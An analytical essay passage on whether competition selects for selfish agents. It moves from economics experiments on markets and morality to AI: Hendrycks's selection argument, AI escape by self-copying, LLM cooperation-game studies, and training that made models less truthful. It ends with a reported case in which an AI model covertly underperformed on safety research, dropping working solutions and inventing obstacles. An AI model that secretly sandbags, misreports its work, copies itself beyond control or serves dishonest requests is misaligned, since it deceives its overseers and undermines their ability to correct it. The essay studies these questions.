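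The remedies Hanson lists include a return to premodern poverty or war, and letting capitalism decide matters such as marriage. In October 2026 he wrote that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find a way to adapt other than mass death and fragmentation.

Bostrom and Hanson both think that people today live under unusually weak selection, and both cite small families as a sign of it. Bostrom wants to protect the values that have flourished under these conditions, while Hanson expects many of them to lead to decline. Hanson doesn't oppose steering in itself. In *Dangers of Competent Governance* he says he can't think of a more promising cure for drift than strong government, provided that it aims to be adaptive in the biological sense, but a government with that aim might tax the hobbyists and subsidise the toilers.

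### Between a free-for-all and a singleton

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but the same land supported more of them, so they tended to win fights over it. Assadi thinks any of three things could prevent such a future: a world government, strong agreements among separate powers, or weapons and defences that make territory easy to hold.

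Property rights, the most familiar protection, let a hobbyist keep what she has even as her share of the world's wealth falls. Courts and police prevent theft as long as the toilers don't control them. There may be no police between the stars, but Hanson's 2008 chapter assumes that even a moderately developed colony can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need. If so, owners might not need a government to protect their property. Property rights don't limit competition for stars that nobody has reached yet, which still go to the fastest colonists.

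A minimum standard can remove an altruist's disadvantage by imposing the same cost on everyone. In the market for contract lawyers, Carla will work for 25 a year, but Dora needs 28 because she gives 3 to a hospital. If the law charges every upload lawyer 3 a year and sends the money to the hospital, Carla needs 28 too. Dora can also work for 28 if she counts the charge as her gift. At that wage there is work for about 3,570 lawyers, and the hospital gets about 10,700 a year whatever the lawyers' motives. But a client who can hire someone like Carla abroad for 25 will do so, unless the government also taxes foreign work or bans it.

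Limits on copying need inspectors who can find hidden copies, perhaps by counting computers and watching who buys electricity. Without any limit, a guaranteed income for uploads would soon bankrupt whoever paid it, since a population that doubles every week grows a millionfold in 20 weeks. Alternatively, the law could treat a person and all their copies as a single unit with one vote and one basic income, so that any new copies would have to share the same income. But somebody would still have to protect the small, comfortable units from the large, hard-working ones.

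Under antitrust law, a regulator that can fine a company or break it up may stop one clan from taking over a whole profession. But the same law may forbid competitors to agree that they will all hold back. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Any of them could have slowed down alone, so their support for a joint slowdown suggests that each expected to lose ground if it did. Amodei's plan that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, relied on the government to restrain everyone, with the power to block risky training.

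No government can do that for its foreign rivals, so countries have to rely on treaties. Assadi's most encouraging example of coordination is a small one from Alanya, in Turkey. In the 1970s, the fishers there limited the number of licences, numbered the fishing spots, drew lots for them, and moved along one spot each day. Anyone who took a good spot out of turn took it from the fisher whose turn it was, who had a strong reason to object, so the fishers could enforce the rules themselves. Countries have also cooperated successfully to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it believes are trying to build a bomb, but it can't force anyone to stop.

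Sovereign states have no court that can hold them to a promise, so a treaty lasts only while each member would lose by breaking it. Whether a member would lose depends partly on how quickly the others find out. If inspectors need 12 weeks to notice that a state has broken a pact not to expand, that state grows by about 1 percent in the meantime if its economy doubles every 15 years, but 64-fold if it doubles every two weeks. Secrecy is another obstacle, because a country may be unable to prove its strength without showing an enemy how to attack it. Assadi hopes that new cryptographic methods will let states reveal only the facts that a bargain requires, and that reliable lie detectors will let leaders prove how determined they are.

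### Early choices or continuing competition

People could lose control of the future even if no AI tries to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Once AI can fill these roles better, a company that still relies on people falls behind one that doesn't, and a state that draws its income from AI has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies and states may all see this happening and still have no reason to stop alone. Humans would then be in much the same position as Bostrom's hobbyists, and the institutions they might ask for help would be changing too.

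In the *Better Futures* essays (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill gives more weight to early decisions. He argues that advanced AI could enforce a constitution or preserve a set of goals almost indefinitely. If star systems are easy to defend, the way people first divide them up could also last. Assadi describes how AI might keep values from changing. Human values shift partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, whereas an AI need not die and can return to an earlier version of itself if its goals drift.

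But an AI that preserves its owners' values perfectly can still lose to one that grows faster. Early choices can determine the long-run outcome only if they also end the competition, or if defence is so easy that slow growth does no harm. On Hanson's account of the frontier, it is too late for such choices once colonists with different values start to leave faster than anyone can follow.

Assadi offers a way to estimate the risk that competition will decide the future, assuming that it will unless one of the three protections exists. Someone might give a world government a 40 percent chance, strong agreements a 30 percent chance if there is no world government, and easy defence a 50 percent chance if there is neither. The chance of having none of them is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 21 percent. To get below 1 percent, that person would need to give each protection about an 80 percent chance,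 assuming that the earlier ones had failed. The true risk could be higher, because a protection might not last. A world government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time that Earth can still support life.

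## What competition does to moral behaviour among people

People have competed in markets for centuries without a singleton to restrain them. If competition removes unselfish agents, people who live by buying and selling might by now be unusually selfish. Economists have looked for signs of this in factories, laboratories and remote villages.

### Child labour and bribes

In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Shleifer (2004) argued that people often blame greed for conduct that competition forces on firms. Suppose three factories employ adults to make shirts that cost 10 each to produce and sell for 12. With child workers, each shirt would cost 8. One owner hires children and cuts the price to 9.50. The other two would lose 0.50 on every shirt if they matched that price, so they must hire children too or close, even if they hate the idea.

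Shleifer also described a milder case, in which the honest owners still make a profit, but a smaller one. He assumed that people buy more ethical conduct when they get richer, as they do with most things. An owner who earns 200,000 a year might give up 20,000 to keep children out of his factory. If price cuts reduce his income to 50,000, he may decide he can't afford to.

Bribery spreads in the same way if it lowers costs. An importer who pays a customs officer 200 to overlook a tariff of 1,000 can undercut his honest rivals, and neither he nor the officer has a reason to tell the police. If an official instead makes the importer pay 200 for a permit he was entitled to anyway, the importer's costs rise and he has a reason to complain. But this kind of bribery can also spread where senior officials sell government jobs, because only people who intend to collect bribes can afford the jobs.

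Competition can change what the owners in these stories do without changing their values, so an observer who saw only the factories might wrongly conclude that it had made them selfish. Shleifer also left open whether such conduct always does harm, since for some poor families the alternative to child labour is malnutrition.

Research on service stations that test car emissions fits his account. According to The Dish's *Competition And Corruption* (2012), stations appear to cheat more when the threat of losing customers to rivals is greater. Drivers want their cars to pass, so a strict station risks sending them to a lenient one.

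Shleifer doubted that consumers, campaigners or regulators could resist cost-cutting practices for long. Protests may work on Nike, which earns extra money from its brand, but not on a subcontractor with no profit to spare. Yet he expected competition to improve ethics in the long run because it makes societies richer, and richer societies spend more on ethical conduct and law enforcement. He thought that their moral views also become less tribal.

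A laboratory experiment by Bartling, Valero and Weber supports part of this reply. Consumers bought a larger share of socially responsible products when the researchers raised their incomes. But the reply depends on growth reaching the people who make the choices. In Hanson's upload economy, output grows rapidly while wages stay close to the cost of hardware, so only the owners, and never Carla, would become rich enough to afford to act more ethically.

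### A mouse for ten euros

In 2013 Armin Falk and Nora Szech published an experiment in which students in Bonn could take ten euros and let a healthy mouse die, or refuse the money and save it. The students had watched a video of mice dying in gas. They learned only afterwards that laboratories would have killed all of these surplus mice anyway, so the experiment saved lives.

Falk and Szech concluded from an experiment with students that markets erode moral values. Of 124 students who decided alone, 46 percent accepted ten euros in exchange for the death of a mouse. Other students bargained in a market, where each seller started with a mouse. If a buyer and a seller agreed on a price, they split 20 euros between them and the mouse died. They played ten rounds, one of which counted. When one buyer faced one seller, 72 percent of sellers accepted ten euros or less at least once. With seven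 buyers and nine sellers, 76 percent did.

Some students never made a trade. *Markets Tempt* quotes Falk and Szech, who put the share at 22 percent of traders in the two-person market and 24 percent in the larger one. When another group considered a list of prices on their own, 27 percent refused even 50 euros.

Refusing may do little good in a large market, where a buyer can turn to someone else. In a paper also called *Homo Moralis*, Deckers, Falk and colleagues (2021) mention Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman's finding that moral standards fall further when each trader can make many trades. Suppose four out of ten sellers would let mice die. At most four mice die if each seller can sell only one, but if there is no limit, those four sellers can supply the whole market, much as Carla's copies did all the legal work.

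Deckers and colleagues also looked at which of Falk and Szech's students took the money. A student who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, was about 8 percentage points less likely to take it. The market also influenced high scorers less. These results count against the view that intelligence leads people to abandon generosity, though differences among students in Bonn are weak evidence about other kinds of minds.

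The students who decided alone made only one decision, while the traders had ten chances to give in. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, therefore varied the market and the number of rounds separately. Pairs of students in Zurich could share 20 francs, or give it up and have the experimenters donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. In the non-market version, one student in each pair made the decision. The table gives the percentage of decision-makers who accepted 10 francs or less for themselves at least once.

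| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41 | 69 |
| Two people bargain in a market | 42 | 75 |

Extra rounds increased the share of students who gave in, but bargaining made no clear difference. The increase is partly due to the counting method, which counts a student who refuses nine times and gives in once as having given in. If students are classified by their median price instead, the share for ten rounds is 57 percent, with or without a market. That is still higher than the 41 percent without repetition, so repetition itself may have some effect. Perhaps people who have behaved well in one round feel entitled to take the money in the next.

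### Buyers who pay extra

In 2015 Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao published a study of laboratory markets that were closer to ordinary shopping. Firms could make a product by a cheap method that cost a bystander money, or pay more to make it with less harm. Many Swiss buyers and sellers chose the less harmful product even though it cost more, and they mostly continued to do so when more sellers competed. The harmful product was more common in the markets run in China, although Chinese and Swiss subjects showed similar concern for others outside the market. In both countries, buyers showed less concern for others than people who made a comparable choice outside a market.

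*Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one later experiment that confirmed the buyers' willingness to pay. It mattered only slightly whether one bystander bore the harm or many shared it.

Buyers like these can keep a scrupulous firm in business. *Abstinence from Child Labor and Profit Seeking*, by Davies, models two firms that compete on price for customers who differ in how much they mind child labour. Both firms earn more if only one uses it, because they then compete less directly for the same customers. Davies uses this to explain why firms that avoid child labour don't support a ban on their rivals' imports. In this model a firm could avoid child labour purely for profit, so its survival wouldn't show that altruists survive.

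Without such buyers, market prices can fail to reflect harm. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues found that prices depended mainly on the relative numbers of buyers and sellers, whether or not the trade hurt a third party.

### Forty-five tests of one question

In *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues examined how much such results depend on the experiment's details. They invited teams of researchers to design online tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour. Ninety-five teams sent in designs. The organisers picked 50 at random and ran the 45 whose teams delivered the software. They randomly assigned 18,123 people to these designs, about 400 to each, with or without competition.

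One team paid people 10 pence for each puzzle they reported solving. In the competitive version, anyone who reported more than a randomly chosen opponent got another 70 pence, so lying paid better. Another team offered a £10 prize to whoever positioned the most sliders on a screen, then asked everyone to divide 50 pence between themselves and a charity.

Competition made behaviour worse by an average of 0.09 standard deviations, which is very little. If you picked one person at random from each condition, the one who had competed would be better behaved about 48 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if competition had no effect.

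Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effect varied between designs with a standard deviation of 0.17, about twice the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. Of the 45 experiments, seven found at least suggestive evidence of harm and two found at least suggestive evidence of a benefit, while the other 36 found nothing clear. The half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly showed no clear average effect.

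Huber and colleagues could attribute only about 6 percent of this variation to the kind of moral behaviour studied, whether there was a money prize, and whether bad behaviour helped people win it. So a reader who saw only one experiment, including the one with mice, could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. All 45 experiments also involved strangers on the internet and small sums of money, so they may understate what people will do to save a business.

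Winning and losing may affect people differently. In *Markets and Morality*, Chen and Reinhart randomly assigned online workers to either individual pay or a tournament. In poorer countries, the tournament led productive workers to donate more and less productive workers to donate less. Shleifer's theory predicts roughly this pattern if the productive workers expected to win.

### Fair offers to strangers

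Some anthropologists and economists have compared whole societies instead. They often use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and another accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A purely selfish second player would accept any positive offer, so a selfish first player who knew this would offer as little as possible.

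*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reports results from this and related games in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers and slash-and-burn farmers. None of the societies behaved as the selfish model predicts. People cooperated more in societies that were more involved in markets, and in those where people gained more by working together. The Machiguenga of Peru, who live mostly in family groups, offered about a quarter of the money on average. The whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who need large crews to make a catch, offered more than half.

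In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, Henrich and colleagues (2010) measured involvement in markets by the share of their calories that people bought, and again found fairer offers where that share was higher. Henrich reported in an article for Evonomics that the stakes in each game were about a day's wage, so the players had reason to take it seriously.

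Even a selfish player may make a fair offer in the ultimatum game. If half of players reject an offer of 10 out of 100, offering 10 earns 45 on average, while offering 40 earns 60 if everyone accepts it. The researchers therefore also used the dictator game, in which the second player can't refuse. The dictator game still measures only how people treat anonymous strangers. Henrich has cautioned that the games draw on norms for market dealings rather than on people's generosity to family and friends.

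It is also hard to tell whether markets made these people fairer. Traders may prefer to settle where strangers already deal honestly, or a religion or government may encourage both trade and fairness. In the 2001 study, individual differences in wealth and other circumstances did not explain how people played, which suggests they were following their group's customs. Henrich and colleagues think that societies whose norms supported exchange among strangers prospered and spread. If so, selection among societies favoured fairness, regardless of how competition affected individuals within them.

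Railways provide better evidence of cause. Max Posch and Itzchak Tzachi Raz studied American counties between 1850 and 1920, when new lines and growing populations improved some counties' access to markets for reasons that had little to do with local culture. Marginal Revolution's *Markets, Culture, and Cooperation in 1850-1920 U.S* (2025) quotes their finding that better access increased tolerance and trust in strangers. Migrants to better-connected places adapted quickly, especially if they were exposed to commerce, so individuals changed within their own lifetimes. But cooperation also shifted away from relatives, which may mean that markets redirected people's concern for others without increasing it.

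One possible reason for such changes is that people return kindness. In *Mean markets or kind commerce?*, Dufwenberg, Johansson-Stenman and colleagues show in theory that trade can make people kinder when they do so, and the results of their experiment were broadly consistent with this.

### Working for less

Dora lost her place in the legal profession because she wanted extra pay to give away. Other altruists look for work that does good in itself, and may ask for less pay to do it. In a survey of Cornell students that the economist Robert Frank published in 1996, nearly nine in ten said they would rather write advertisements for the American Cancer Society than for Camel cigarettes at the same salary. On average they wanted about $24,000 a year more to switch to Camel, though the choice was hypothetical and they did not have to give up any pay.

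Evidence from actual pay is mixed. In 1983 Burton Weisbrod estimated that public interest lawyers earned about 20 percent less than similar lawyers in private practice. In 1988 John Goddeeris questioned whether they had given up that much, because the people who choose public interest law might not have earned more elsewhere. Laura Leete used 1990 US census data to compare similar workers in similar jobs and found no overall pay gap between non-profits and firms, though non-profits paid more in some industries and less in others.

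Hedblom, Hickman and List ran a more direct test in 2019 by setting up a real company and hiring people. When they advertised the work as socially useful, 25 percent more people applied, about as many as a 36 percent pay rise would have attracted. The people hired this way also did more and better work.

Suppose a non-profit clinic would spend 60 percent of its budget on wages at market rates, but its nurses will work for 10 percent less than a firm would pay them. The clinic saves 6 percent of its budget, which it can spend on patients who can't pay while charging the others the same as a firm does. Similarly, as noted earlier, an AI that wants no pay can underbid one that does. But as the clinic grows, it may run out of devoted nurses and have to pay the going rate. A firm can also attract devoted nurses by advertising a good cause, and then keep the savings as profit.

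In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) argue that stronger competition leaves the ethics of profitable suppliers unchanged but may lower the standards of non-profits and highly ethical suppliers. As Baland (2026) explains, the owner in their model pays for ethical conduct partly out of conscience and partly because customers can see it and will pay for it. Neither motive depends on how many rivals she has.

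For example, a jeans maker can fit filters to keep dye out of a river. The first filter adds 1 to the cost of each pair, the second 2, the third 3 and the fourth 4. For each filter, buyers pay 2.50 more a pair, and the owner would give up another 1 a pair for the river. She fits three, because each filter is worth 3.50 a pair to her and the fourth would cost 4. She would do the same whether she made 10 a pair or 2.

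A selfish rival fits two filters and makes 0.50 more profit per pair than she does. If competition cuts his profit to 0.20 per pair, she loses 0.30 on every pair and must remove a filter, find a donor or close. In Shleifer's account, she might remove a filter sooner, because she would care less about the river as she got poorer.

*The Morality of Markets. A Critique* (2025) disputes that markets reliably reward ethical conduct, and argues that competition helps less ethical suppliers push out highly ethical ones. On either view, owners who do more good than their customers will pay for are most at risk.

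### Minutes, decades and generations

The experiments measure how competition changes behaviour over an hour or so, and the railway study tracks changes over decades. Neither measures the process in the selection claim, in which altruists become rarer because selfish agents multiply faster. For example, a student who saved a mouse gave up ten euros, but was no less likely to have children or pass on her values.

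In people, that process could be much too slow to notice. Suppose half of a population is altruistic and altruists leave 1 percent fewer successors per generation. After ten generations, or about 250 years, they would still make up 47.5 percent. We have no dictator-game results from 250 years ago to compare with today's, so we couldn't detect a change of that size. People who succeed in business also don't reliably have larger families, and children learn values from many people besides their parents.

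Andreoni and Miller's students grew up in one of the world's most commercial societies and were still generous, which counts against the idea that markets quickly eliminate altruists. Their generosity doesn't rule out a small disadvantage that adds up over many generations. If software copied itself once a day, the same 1 percent disadvantage would reduce altruists from half the population to 1 percent in about 15 months.

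## Whether competition is making AI systems selfish

AI companies replace their models far faster than people have children, so if competition removes unselfish agents, the effect might appear in AI long before anyone could detect it in people.

### Hendrycks's three conditions

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that natural selection will probably make the most influential AI systems selfish. He relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: members of a population must differ, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some types must spread faster than others. AI systems seem to meet all three. Many different models exist, developers build new ones from the designs and data of old ones, and the models that customers prefer get more use and more imitators.

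Hendrycks thought the traits that spread would often be bad for people. An AI that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid getting caught, so a company using the second will sometimes beat a company using the first. An AI that is hard to switch off will also last longer. Suppose two bookkeeping programs do equally good work, but the second has so many links to a client's other systems that removing it is a nuisance. If 30 percent of clients drop the first program each year and 10 percent drop the second, after five years the first has kept 17 percent of its clients and the second 59 percent.

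Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, intentionally or not, so neither program has to want to survive for its behaviour to be selfish. Even an AI that puts a bookkeeper out of work may count. Biologists call genes selfish in much the same sense. An AI can be selfish in this sense without having final goals that concern only its own welfare, survival or wealth. Programs that nobody can remove could do people a lot of harm even if none of them cared about itself.

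### Dogs, cats and software

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but point out that dogs do too. Breeders kill dogs that attack people, or stop them from having pups, so most dogs are friendly. Lewontin's conditions do not specify who or what does the selecting, and that largely determines which traits spread.

Boudry and Friederich think people are breeding AI in the same way. Developers decide which systems to build and release, and they try to weed out deceitful ones. In a popular version of *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry adds that companies hurry to correct a chatbot that encourages suicide or tries to break up a journalist's marriage. But an army may breed AI to kill, as some people breed dogs to fight. People would still control which of these systems get copied, so the systems would count as domesticated,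 but they would hardly be safe.

Competition between AI developers need not make their systems selfish. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash. But crashes are easy to see, and a customer may not be able to tell an honest AI from one that only sounds honest. Hendrycks warned that people reward an AI for saying what they already believe, which favours flattery over truth.

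An AI might also understand what its breeders want and hide its selfish goals from them. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so its deception can't explain how selection made it selfish. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but a selfish goal could also arise by accident in training. Breeders who judge only by behaviour would then be as likely to keep an AI that hides such a goal as an honest one.

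### What would count as escape

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are a borderline case, since most roam and choose their own mates. By the same standard, AI would go feral if it made copies of itself without human supervision, as a computer virus does, and the copies competed for computing time and money.

A program that copied itself onto a stranger's server would have escaped, but selection could not act until the copies differed. Then the copies that were best at acquiring computers would become more common, whether or not they were useful to people. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be dangerous. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry again calls Darwinian selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, in software as much as in biology.

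People could also give up control on purpose. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagined an army that walls off a stretch of jungle and lets millions of robots fight over a factory inside. The factory then builds more of the winners. The army would own the factory, but it would no longer choose which robots to build.

An AI that designs its own successors is a harder case. Boudry and Friederich argue that the AI would choose its successors much as a breeder chooses dogs, so this would not be blind evolution. But if many such AIs competed, those whose choices led to the fastest growth would become the most common, however much foresight each of them had.

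Human control may also make little difference if rivals dictate how people use it. The honest shirt-maker in Shleifer's example controlled his factory and still had to hire children or close. An AI company can be in the same position, and so can a government if gradual disempowerment happens.

### Models that learn to sell

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated readers, all played by another AI, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winning version. A second method also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

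In most cases the trained models won more readers than the originals did, but they also became less truthful. The original rates of untruthful text were low, so the relative increases look larger than the absolute ones. After training with comments, the Llama model made misleading sales pitches 2.6 percent of the time, up from 2.3 percent. That is a 14 percent increase, or about three more misleading pitches on a test set of 1,024 products. One false claim was that a watch case was made of silicone, when the product description did not mention the material.

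In the social media results, disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of the Qwen model's posts but fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent of the Llama model's. More deception also didn't always come with more success. With the simpler training method, the Qwen model misled customers in 1.4 percent of its pitches, up from 0.9 percent, but sold almost no better than before.

A false claim about a watch case does not benefit the model that makes it. Any extra sales go to the seller, who is the model's principal (the person or organisation it acts for). So the experiment is evidence that training for sales can produce dishonest service, not that it produces selfish goals. An honest seller might not want such service, which is a problem for the comparison with dogs. The simulated customers selected for persuasive pitches, and in most cases this also made the pitches more misleading.

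Some principals want their agents to act dishonestly. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, cites a finding by Köbis and colleagues that AI agents complied with 79 to 98 percent of requests to behave dishonestly, compared with 42 percent for human agents. A person who cheats for an employer may risk prison or a bad conscience, so an AI that wants nothing for itself may be easier to corrupt than a moderately selfish employee.

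Simpler programs can learn to overcharge customers without being told to. Calvano and colleagues let learning programs set prices in simulated markets, and the programs learned to collude, which would have earned their owners extra profit.

Researchers could learn more from tests in which a language model runs a whole simulated business, but such tests are still rare. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only two benchmarks with several interacting agents among the hundreds on popular AI leaderboards in April 2026. One was Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. A model that cheated its way to a large bank balance there would still be pursuing a score that its testers had set, and it could not spend the money.

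### Keeping the points

Cooperation games seem to test selfishness more directly, because a model decides how much to keep for itself. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared models that answer at once with related models that first reason at length.

In the public goods game, four players start with 100 points each and can keep them or put them into a common pot. The pot doubles, and the players share it equally. A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 back, but if everyone contributes, each ends up with 200. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can keep 100 points or give them to the other, who receives double. In the dictator game, one player divides 100 points between themselves and another player. Each model played each game 100 times.

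| Model | Average share given away as dictator (percent) | Times it cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Times it contributed to the pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 95 | 96 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42 | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30 | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49 | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41 | 100 | 99 |
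| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 32 | 96 | 93 |

In every pair, the reasoning model gave or contributed less. Li and Shirado also produced the effect within a single model. When they made GPT-4o reason through 15 steps before deciding, it contributed 33 percent of the time instead of 96 percent.

Li and Shirado call this "calculated greed", but a model gains nothing by keeping its 100 points, because they can't be exchanged for anything. The instructions also don't say what a player should aim for, so a model may treat the question as an exercise in game theory, where the standard answer is to keep the points.

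DeepSeek-R1's results fit that explanation better than greed. It never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or contributed to the pot, yet it gave away 28 percent of its points in the dictator game, where keeping everything is just as clearly the selfish choice. Andreoni and Miller's students were almost as generous when a token was worth the same to both people. R1 may have learned from its training texts what theorists recommend in some games and what people usually do in others.

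Li and Shirado suggest that reasoning methods were partly influenced by programs built to beat people at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. That is a guess, and Claude 3.7's results show that a model can reason at length and still contribute almost every time.

They also had o1 and GPT-4o play ten rounds together in groups of four. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it profited from GPT-4o's contributions. But all-GPT-4o groups earned about five times as much as all-o1 groups. Which model did better therefore depended on how they were grouped, as with Hamilton's animals. A customer who compared the two models within a mixed group would choose o1, but one who needed four copies to work together would do better with GPT-4o.

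Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used a longer game. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents received 20 tokens each and could put tokens into a common pot, which grew by 60 percent before they shared it. Agents could also join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. People in an earlier version of the game had contributed 18.3 tokens on average. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 and GPT-4o 13.7, but the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini contributed only 9.2 and 5.4.

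The results for another reasoning model, o3-mini, don't fit the title so well. It contributed 9.3 tokens on its lowest reasoning setting, 11.1 on the middle one and 12.6 on the highest, although its contributions on the highest setting varied widely. These prompts did not state a goal either, so we can't tell from the results whether the model was acting selfishly or guessing what the experimenters wanted.

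### Do the results hold for newer models?

The gap between reasoning and other models has not held up well. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models on four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and told each model to maximise its own points. In single games, the recent models nearly always refused to cooperate, whether or not they reasoned first. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The recent models were serving a principal who had told them to play selfishly.

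Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games, mostly over ten rounds, with prompts that gave the rules and the history. In the cooperation games, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was tested in both studies, cooperated about 70 percent of the time in Affonso's games and almost never in Tewolde and colleagues' single-round games. The studies differed in both game length and instructions, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference. But a model whose own goal was to maximise points would try to do so without being told.

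Affonso found that the company behind a model predicted cooperation better than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation. Cooperation fell from 50 percent in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8 to 57 percent over successive versions of Google's Gemini Flash. These companies compete for many of the same customers, so if the market were steadily making models less cooperative, cooperation should have fallen in both companies' models.

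Some of Affonso's comparisons are shaky. The larger models, including Opus 4.6, played only against fixed strategies, one of which always cooperates, while the smaller models also played one another. The larger models played each opponent only once in each game.

A model's choice in the last round is better evidence of why it cooperates, because nobody can punish it afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, much like the far-sighted egoist whom Crocker defended on the extropians' list. Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 percent of the time in round ten, whereas people usually cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's models may value cooperation for its own sake, but allows that they may not think backwards from the end of the game.

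de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, found similar differences in 20-round games with Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. Some models kept cooperating to the end and others regularly defected in the last round. Before that, the models responded mainly to how their partner played and to what they had heard about the partner. They also played a game in which cooperating is always best for oneself. The newer models almost always cooperated in it, but older ones often failed to see the point. That is a reason not to read much kindness or greed into the older models' choices.

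Cooperation can also depend on details that should hardly matter to an agent with a firm selfish goal. In a public goods game in *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 4 Scout cooperated 100 percent of the time when it could see no earlier rounds and about 70 percent of the time when it could see 80. Gemma 3 cooperated every time in both conditions. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Gemini, Grok and one Qwen model cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma after learning that someone had measured how similar the players were, without seeing the score. Even a selfish program has a reason to cooperate with a partner that will make the same choice, so the second result is not clear evidence of kindness either.

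### Selecting the winners

Most of these experiments measure only how a model behaves, but Tewolde and colleagues also simulated selection to see which models would spread. They began with equal numbers of their six models and, at each of 1,000 steps, raised the share of whichever models scored best against the current population. On their scale, 0 is the average score if everyone defects and 1 is the average if everyone cooperates.

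| Rules of the game | Average score before selection | Average score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single game, nothing added | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Players can let a mediator choose for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Players can sign binding contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A contract can give even a selfish player a reason to cooperate. In one prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If a contract makes a lone defector pay the other player 2, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

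Selection drove cooperators out of the single game, but when players could sign contracts, it drove out occasional defectors. GPT-4o did badly under both rules, partly because it sometimes chose at random to stay unpredictable. The models were instructed to be selfish throughout, so the cooperation that spread was not altruism. Its spread does show that competition between AIs with selfish instructions need not favour the ones that defect.

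A good reputation helped much less. When players changed partners every round and could see one another's records, the average score was only 0.2 to 0.3. The models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record. Agents that mostly deal with strangers may therefore need enforceable contracts.

### Poor work on safety research

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. An employee who secretly does less than she could is usually saving effort. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16 percent when it was described as research to make AI more capable.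 The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap.

The model gains no free time by working badly, but it could have other selfish reasons to do so. Some safety research makes AI easier to control, and an AI that wanted to survive unchanged might want such research to fail. However, OpenAI found that the drop in performance coincided with the model's ethical doubts, and thought the model could arguably have been right to refuse many of these tasks openly. One such task was teaching models to evade monitors, which an AI that wanted to escape human control would have little reason to do badly.

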